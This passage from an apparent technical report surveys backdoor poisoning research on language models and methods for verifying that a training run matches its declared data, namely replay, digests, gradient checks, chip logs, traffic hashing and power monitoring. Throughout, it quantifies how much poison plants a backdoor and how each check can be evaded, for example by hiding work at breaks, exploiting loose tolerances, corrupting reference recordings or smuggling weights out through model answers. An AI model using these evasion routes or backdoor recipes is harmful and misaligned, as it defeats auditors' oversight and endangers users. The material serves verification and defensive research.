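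More complicated behavior can require far more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models to work as command-line agents and tried to make them run an attacker's program when they saw a trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded in the finished agents. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, and a trigger based on ordinary file paths, the largest model ran the program at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. That fell to 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters.

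Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, consider a publisher that poisons its own model, similar to the dishonest developer here. They fine-tuned agents to leak a user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year, without mentioning it in their replies. In 161 runs on a model with four billion weights, fine-tuning never installed the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and commonly did from about 1,000.

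| Hidden behavior | Stage of training | Largest model | Amount that worked | Amount that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining | 13 billion weights | 250 documents | 100 documents |
| Switch from English to German | Resumed pretraining | 6.9 billion | 4 full batches | — |
| Running an attacker's program | Pretraining, then clean later stages | 4 billion | About 500,000 documents | 250 documents |
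| Leaking credentials | Fine-tuning | 8 billion | About 1,000 examples in most runs | Fewer than 750 examples |

The threshold for leaking credentials comes from the four-billion-weight model, because Pallakonda and colleagues didn't repeat the full set of runs on the larger one.

In the 77-day job, 0.1% of the run would take just under two hours, which is too long for one quick restart but could fit into a longer stop or several shorter ones. However, Hu and colleagues spread their poisoned data throughout pretraining, so their results don't show that two hours in one block would have the same effect.

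The effects of hidden training also have to survive any later training. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost vanished. That fine-tuning directly opposed the hidden behavior, and a laboratory could arrange such training only if it knew what to look for. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three later stages of clean training that didn't target it. An undeclared segment near the end of the run has less clean training to survive than one in the first week.

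The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, among models with up to four billion weights. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that larger models lost more of the poison's effect during instruction tuning. The smallest, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. That poison made models prefer one named entity to another and had no trigger, which may explain why the two findings differ. Neither finding is strong evidence about models with hundreds of billions of weights.

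An auditor who obtains the undeclared data may still misjudge it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model instructed to answer in German. The requests for these lists all included the name Michael, and the lists contained no German. On its own, this data had no visible effect. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists from requests without that name, the model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

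The clean examples apparently taught the model to associate German with the name. A test on the undeclared data alone would have found nothing wrong. Clarke and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in one training set, so clean data in a later segment may not have the same effect.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found that clean data helps hide a backdoor. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the models that learned to leak credentials also leaked them without the trigger, which makes them easier to catch. A backdoor trained in a short segment of only poisoned data might therefore be easy to detect, although the Pythia model still wrote English without the trigger. Its poisoned examples contained plenty of ordinary English, which may have served the same purpose as separate clean examples.

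These experiments don't show that a few minutes of hidden training can change a model in any way the developer likes. The backdoors link a trigger to a narrow response, and teaching a broad skill, such as designing a weapon, may take more than a few hundred documents. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a model's performance on clean text worsens roughly as a power of the fraction of its training data that is corrupted. A tiny fraction therefore does little general harm, so the loss curve is unlikely to reveal a backdoor planted with a few hundred documents.

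## Can re-running segments or watching the hardware reveal undeclared training?

Comparing digests tests the joins between segments, but it can't reveal hidden training within a segment. Detecting that depends on replay, which means re-running part of the training from a recorded checkpoint to see whether the listed data and settings produce the next recorded state.

Comparing digests at the joins takes far less computation than replaying segments. The hypothetical 2,048-chip job has about 45 joins, and a computer can compare 45 pairs almost instantly. Replaying one of its 46 segments would occupy the same cluster for about 1.7 days. A verifier can therefore check every join but only a sample of the training between them. AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, uses both checks and recomputes only if the digests match, since a replay from altered data would prove nothing.

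### How close a replay has to come

Choi and colleagues measure the error of a replay as:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½ (‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)]

Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the weights in the developer's checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, and Ŵᵢ is the weights the verifier gets by training from Wᵢ₋₁ on the listed data. The double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all weights. The formula divides the distance between Wᵢ and Ŵᵢ by the average distance they moved from Wᵢ₋₁. If both moved 10 units and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 0.2 / 10, or 2%.

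Even an honest segment may have some error, because rounding differs between machines and the differences accumulate over many steps. The verifier therefore has to accept any error below some tolerance. As a guide to setting that tolerance, Choi and colleagues suggest training on the same honest segment several times and measuring how far apart the results end up.

### What three tests caught in 2023

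Choi and colleagues' experiments clearly show what replay adds to tests that need less compute, though the model they used was small even by 2023 standards. The team trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps on web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They then falsified the record by gluing, interpolation, data addition and data subtraction.

The test that needs the least compute measures how far the weights moved in each segment. When Choi and colleagues joined two runs after the ninth checkpoint, the jump in the weights was obvious. Interpolated checkpoints can hide such a jump, so detecting them requires another test.

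That test uses memorization. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues subtract the model's loss on a training example from its average loss on unseen text. If the loss is 3.12 on the example and averages 3.20 on unseen text, the memorization score is 0.08. On average, the score peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the example, then fades. Testing 1% of the data was enough to show that the interpolated checkpoints had no such peak. In the glued record, memorization of the earlier segments stopped abruptly at the join, because the second run had never trained on them in that order.

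The verifier can use the same effect to estimate the most listed data a developer could have skipped. It measures how much each example's score rose during the segment and finds the level below which 10% of unseen examples fall. Examples that the job trained on rarely fall that low, but skipped ones do about 10% of the time because they are also unseen. If 2% of the listed examples are below the level, the developer could have skipped at most about 2/10, or 20%, of them. With GPT-2, this estimate separated honest segments from segments in which the developer had skipped just 5% of the data. It also gave tight limits for models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, but not for one with 70 million.

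The verifier can't run a memorization test on text it doesn't have, so it needs the other two tests to detect undeclared data. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% computer code to a single segment. The memorization scores looked normal, but the weights moved suspiciously far in that segment, and a replay confirmed that the declared data didn't produce the reported checkpoint. A developer could avoid the large weight change by skipping as much declared data as it adds, or perhaps by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while.

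Much smaller additions are harder to detect. Each GPT-2 segment contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% of a segment is about 25 million. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models would fill less than one batch in this experiment. An addition that small may not cause a jump that the verifier could use to choose which segment to replay, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect inserted backdoors. The memorization tests used about 1.3% as much computing as training, while replay uses as much as the training it repeats.

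### The odds of replaying the right segment

Without a clue about where to look, the verifier has to choose segments at random. *SciCheck*, the November 2026 system that commits to its checkpoints once per epoch, replays ten random segments of 50 steps each. If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated and the verifier replays *k*, the chance of catching at least one is:

P(detection) ≥ 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

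If 10% of a run is fabricated, ten replays have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of catching it, and 29 replays have a 95% chance. The experiments agreed fairly well with the formula, although the models had at most about 500,000 weights. Between 31% and 49% of runs that were 10% fabricated passed ten replays, compared with the predicted 35%.

The same ten replays would catch a single altered segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time, depending on how many segments the run had. AFTUNE's formula gives the exact odds when the verifier never draws the same item twice. If *a* of *N* segments are altered, the chance of missing them all is C(N − a, k) / C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For a run of 400 segments, this gives:

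| Altered segments | Detection with 10 replays | Detection with 29 replays | Replays needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 7.3% | 380 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 26% | 211 |
| 40 | 66% | 96% | 28 |

If the 77-day job were divided into 400 equal segments, each would last about 4.6 hours. Replaying ten of them would take the full cluster 46 hours and leave a 97.5% chance of missing a single altered segment. The four poisoned batches that planted a backdoor in the Pythia model would easily fit into one segment.

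Cutting the run into shorter segments doesn't help much. If the hidden change fits into one segment, the chance of finding it equals the share of the run that the verifier repeats, however long the segments are. A 95% chance therefore requires repeating 95% of the original training. This makes random replay poor at catching a developer who added 80 seconds of training, though it is good at catching one who skipped a tenth of the work.

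The verifier could concentrate on segments that end at a break, where it is convenient to hide work. With 45 such segments, replaying ten at random would give a 22% chance of checking any particular one. But a developer who expected this would hide the work elsewhere.

The draw must therefore stay secret, but *SciCheck* can leak information about it. To save disk space, it lets the trainer delete most of an epoch's checkpoints once the verifier has drawn from that epoch. If the number of draws is fixed at ten, a trainer who has seen all ten knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. The proposed remedy is to give every segment the same independent chance of being drawn, so that the trainer cannot predict future draws from past ones.

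A loose tolerance can also let a bad segment through. *SciCheck* divides the replay error by the distance the replay moved, so a segment in which the trainer did nothing has an error of 1. For an image classifier whose calculations weren't exactly repeatable, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. One segment passed with an error of 0.58 and a tolerance of 0.65, although the trainer had stopped after 35 of the 50 steps.

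Training logs are no substitute for replay. *SciCheck* also examined gradient statistics that the trainer reported at each step. When a forger copied statistics from an earlier epoch and added a little noise, none of the three detectors did much better than chance at telling the forged run from an honest one.

*SciCheck* doesn't yet require the segments to join up or to end at the submitted model. Someone could commit honest segments from one run and submit a model from another, and every replay would pass. Comparing digests at the joins and at the end would prevent this with almost no overhead, but *SciCheck* leaves that to a full implementation.

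### Replaying a few layers at a time

AFTUNE, published in March 2026, reduces the size of each replay. It divides the model into groups of consecutive layers and the run into groups of consecutive steps. A block is one group of layers during one group of steps. For each block, the training job records the weights and optimizer state at the start and end, and hashes the values that pass between neighboring groups of layers at every step. A TEE can then recompute one block without holding the whole model.

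The output of layers 1 to 4 is the input to layers 5 to 8, so one digest serves both blocks, and a developer can't give them different versions of that output. Likewise, the state at the end of one group of steps is the starting state for the next.

For Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights, the costs depended on the block size:

| Layers × steps per block | Extra training time | Storage per 2,048 examples | Time to check a block |
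|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
| 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
| 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |

Checking small blocks instead of whole segments improves the odds of catching some kinds of tampering. If a developer swaps in poisoned examples and computes everything else honestly, only the block containing the first layers fails to match the declared data, so a verifier worried about poisoning can check only those input blocks. In a model with ten groups of layers, the computing needed for ten full replays would cover the input blocks of about 100 segments, which raises the chance of detection in the earlier example from 2.5% to 25%. A verifier who checked only input blocks would miss a direct edit to a later layer.

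AFTUNE can also detect some edits that were too small for Choi and colleagues' tests. In its experiments, backdoors planted by editing weights, including with BadEdit, changed the weights far more than honest rounding did. The verifier still has to check a block that contains the edit. When an attacker changed 10% of the weights at one step, checking half of all blocks caught the change only half the time with groups of four layers, or 75% of the time with groups of two.

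Storage would be a serious problem in pretraining. At 179 gigabytes per 2,048 examples, the 92 million sequences that led to the model in the 100,000-step example would need about 8 petabytes. AFTUNE is designed for fine-tuning, where the customer supplies a fairly small dataset and trusts the starting model.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

A single distance can hide a large change to a few weights among billions of small differences. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, compare gradients instead:

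1. The trainer saves its state at regular intervals and publishes a digest of the whole sequence.
2. The verifier draws some intervals at random, loads each starting state and repeats the training.
3. It computes the gradient on one batch twice, once with its own final weights and once with the trainer's.
4. It compares the two gradients value by value. The median difference, the 90th percentile and other points in the distribution must each stay below a limit.

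Su and colleagues set the limits by running honest training on ten types of GPU and recording the largest differences. They tripled the limits for use against attackers. Even without this extra margin, the limits wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps in the main tests.

The gradient check's advantage over the weight-distance check grows with the length of the replayed interval. Su and colleagues simulated a trainer that nudges the model toward wrong answers as strongly as it can without failing the check. On Qwen3-4B, none of these attacks got past a weight-distance check that replayed one step at a time, but 13% did at 100 steps and all of them did at 2,000. None got past the gradient check at any interval length. Long intervals matter because they reduce storage. Saving every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage for a million-step job from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes.

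OVIG also closes the gap in *SciCheck*. It requires neighboring intervals to share one recorded state, the first state to match the declared starting model, and the last to match the returned model.

These are the best replay results here, but they come from fine-tuning. The attack on Qwen3-4B changed a 25-million-weight part of the model, and OVIG's scope excludes attacks aimed directly at the optimizer state. Sampling can also miss a single bad interval, which has a 95% chance of escaping detection when 5% of 500 intervals are checked.

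Su and colleagues rely on money to make up for this. The trainer pays a deposit and loses some or all of it if a replay fails. Suppose cheating saves no computing, the chance of detection is *p*, and honest work fails by mistake with probability *q*. Cheating then doesn't pay if:

(fee + penalty) × (p − q) > (1 − p) × value of the hidden change

With *p* at 2.5% and *q* at 0.5%, the fee and penalty together must exceed about 49 times what the hidden change is worth to the trainer. Losses that large could deter a contractor who wants to save a little electricity, but it is harder to set a deposit for a developer who might place a very high value on a secret backdoor in a widely used model.

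### What replay needs after a hardware change

The verifier needs machines that can reproduce each segment, though the results needn't match the developer's bit for bit. Su and colleagues tested three GPU types and found that limits calibrated on one pairing caused no false rejections on the others. Replay may therefore still be possible when a replacement machine is of a different type, at least for small fine-tuning jobs.

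If a developer uses chips that nobody else can buy, Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier could ask the developer to re-run a chosen segment on the developer's own cluster, saving checkpoints closer together. The verifier then picks one of the shorter stretches and repeats the request until the stretch is short enough to check independently. A segment of 830 steps, divided by ten each time, would shrink to 83 steps and then to about eight.

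The old machines may also be gone. Marin's 32B run switched to a different type of TPU partway through, so replaying its first and last segments on matching hardware would require two kinds of cluster. It would be sensible to replay some segments before the developer gives up the machines that ran them.

Replay also requires checkpoints, and keeping one for each of 400 segments of the 2,048-chip job would take 336 terabytes. AFTUNE can save fewer and rebuild the missing ones by repeating the training from an earlier checkpoint, but each rebuilt state must match its recorded digest exactly. This requires deterministic calculations and consistent hardware and software, so a rebuild may fail if it spans a break that changed the hardware or software. Developers who expect a job to be replayed should therefore save a full checkpoint at every such break.

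When a job recovers without stopping, it often saves no checkpoint at the interruption. The verifier then has to start from an earlier checkpoint and reproduce the interruption, including which replica was missing, how many steps it missed, and when it read its remaining examples.

The replay also needs the rest of the training state. If the random-number generator restarted at the break and nobody recorded its new state, an honest segment could have a large error, and the verifier couldn't tell whether the missing state or hidden training caused it.

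Different segments may need different tolerances. If the verifier chooses one tolerance loose enough for the least repeatable hardware in the run, the developer can hide more undeclared training in segments run on more repeatable hardware. Setting a tolerance for each hardware arrangement avoids this, but the verifier has to do honest test runs on each arrangement.

### Snapshots taken by the chips

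Re-running segments checks only the training that the developer recorded. If the developer copies a checkpoint and secretly trains a second model from it, every recorded segment can still pass. Detecting the second run requires evidence from a source the developer doesn't control.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed having the chips keep a log. According to Ansari's summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), firmware on each chip would periodically save a snapshot of the weights, hash it, and store the hash or send it to a server that the verifier trusts. Inspectors would later examine the logs from a sample of chips and ask the developer for a training record that explains them. They could check that record on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

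Such a log would be useful at breaks because it could continue while the job was stopped. If snapshots showed weights changing during a supposedly idle hour, that would need an explanation. Short episodes of training could still go undetected. If a chip took one snapshot an hour at an unpredictable moment, 80 seconds of hidden training would coincide with a snapshot about 2% of the time. Later snapshots would include the altered weights, but detecting the alteration would again require replay.

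Ansari places the proposal in the "requires R&D" category, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

### Recording the cluster's traffic

An inspector could also monitor the data entering and leaving a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on every data connection between the cluster and the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic and gives the inspector only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and must produce any part the inspector later requests, so that a secure facility can check it against the declared work.

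Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Passive splitters in the optical fiber give the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. The device also rewrites unused fields in the traffic and evens out its timing, because an operator could hide messages in either.

The device is meant to stop an operator from secretly taking the results of undeclared work out of the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly prevent the work. The device could help against a secret second model, whose weights would have to leave the cluster to be used elsewhere. It does much less against an off-record segment of the declared run, because the result leaves openly as part of the released model.

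Monitoring inbound traffic might reveal undeclared training data, but it could miss a small amount. A set of 250 poisoned documents is only a few megabytes and could arrive among ordinary files, or a model inside the cluster could write the documents there. The proposal doesn't limit incoming covert messages.

Even outgoing traffic has a sizeable loophole, because a language model's answers can carry hidden information in their choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could smuggle out about 40 megabits a second from a cluster of 200,000 GPUs serving users at full capacity, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would largely close this channel.

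Taps on the links between machines inside the cluster would be more relevant to breaks in a run. They could capture the values used in training, and perhaps the state that a replacement machine copies from a neighbor's memory. Cankaya and colleagues leave those taps to later work, and nobody has yet demonstrated the outer device in hardware.

### Measuring the current

An inspector can also monitor a GPU's electricity supply, without relying on its software. In November 2026, Kimpson clamped a probe around the supply cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). A program learned the current patterns of the declared work, which was idling or serving a language model, and flagged anything different. The data it learned from included no examples of training.

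The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. For continuous monitoring, Kimpson had it raise an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared serving, the shortest of which lasted 5.1 seconds, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

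Such monitoring could let a verifier check what the chips were doing during a pause between segments, instead of taking the developer's word for it. If the developer reports that the cluster was idle for ten minutes, 80 seconds of training in that time is well within the range that the monitor detected.

The monitor can't detect undeclared training hidden within declared training. It checks whether the current looks like declared work, and training on a poisoned batch would probably look much like training on a clean one. In one of Kimpson's experiments, the monitor stopped flagging a separate fine-tuning run altogether when full fine-tuning made up 7% of the recordings it had learned from. An inspector who accepts training as declared work has to include it in the reference recordings, and the monitor then has no basis for flagging more of it.

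A dishonest operator could exploit this by training secretly while the inspector records the reference. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold completely hid one of the disguised runs. The monitor raised no extra alarms on honest work, so nothing looked wrong. Inspectors therefore need to witness the reference recordings and occasionally run known training to check that the alarm sounds, though even the known training did not expose this corruption of the reference.

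An alarm doesn't show that a model learned anything, because the monitor reacted the same way to a run that computed updates and threw them all away. At the false-alarm rate Kimpson measured on idle hardware, 2,048 monitored GPUs would produce about 245 false alarms an hour. Training across the cluster should trigger many monitors at once, so inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms. However, Kimpson tested only one GPU and a model with 168 million weights.

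During a real restart, the hardware still loads the checkpoint and compiles code, so the reference would have to include this activity to avoid constant alarms. The steps that the job repeats after a crash are training, so the current alone can't show whether they use the declared batches or different ones.
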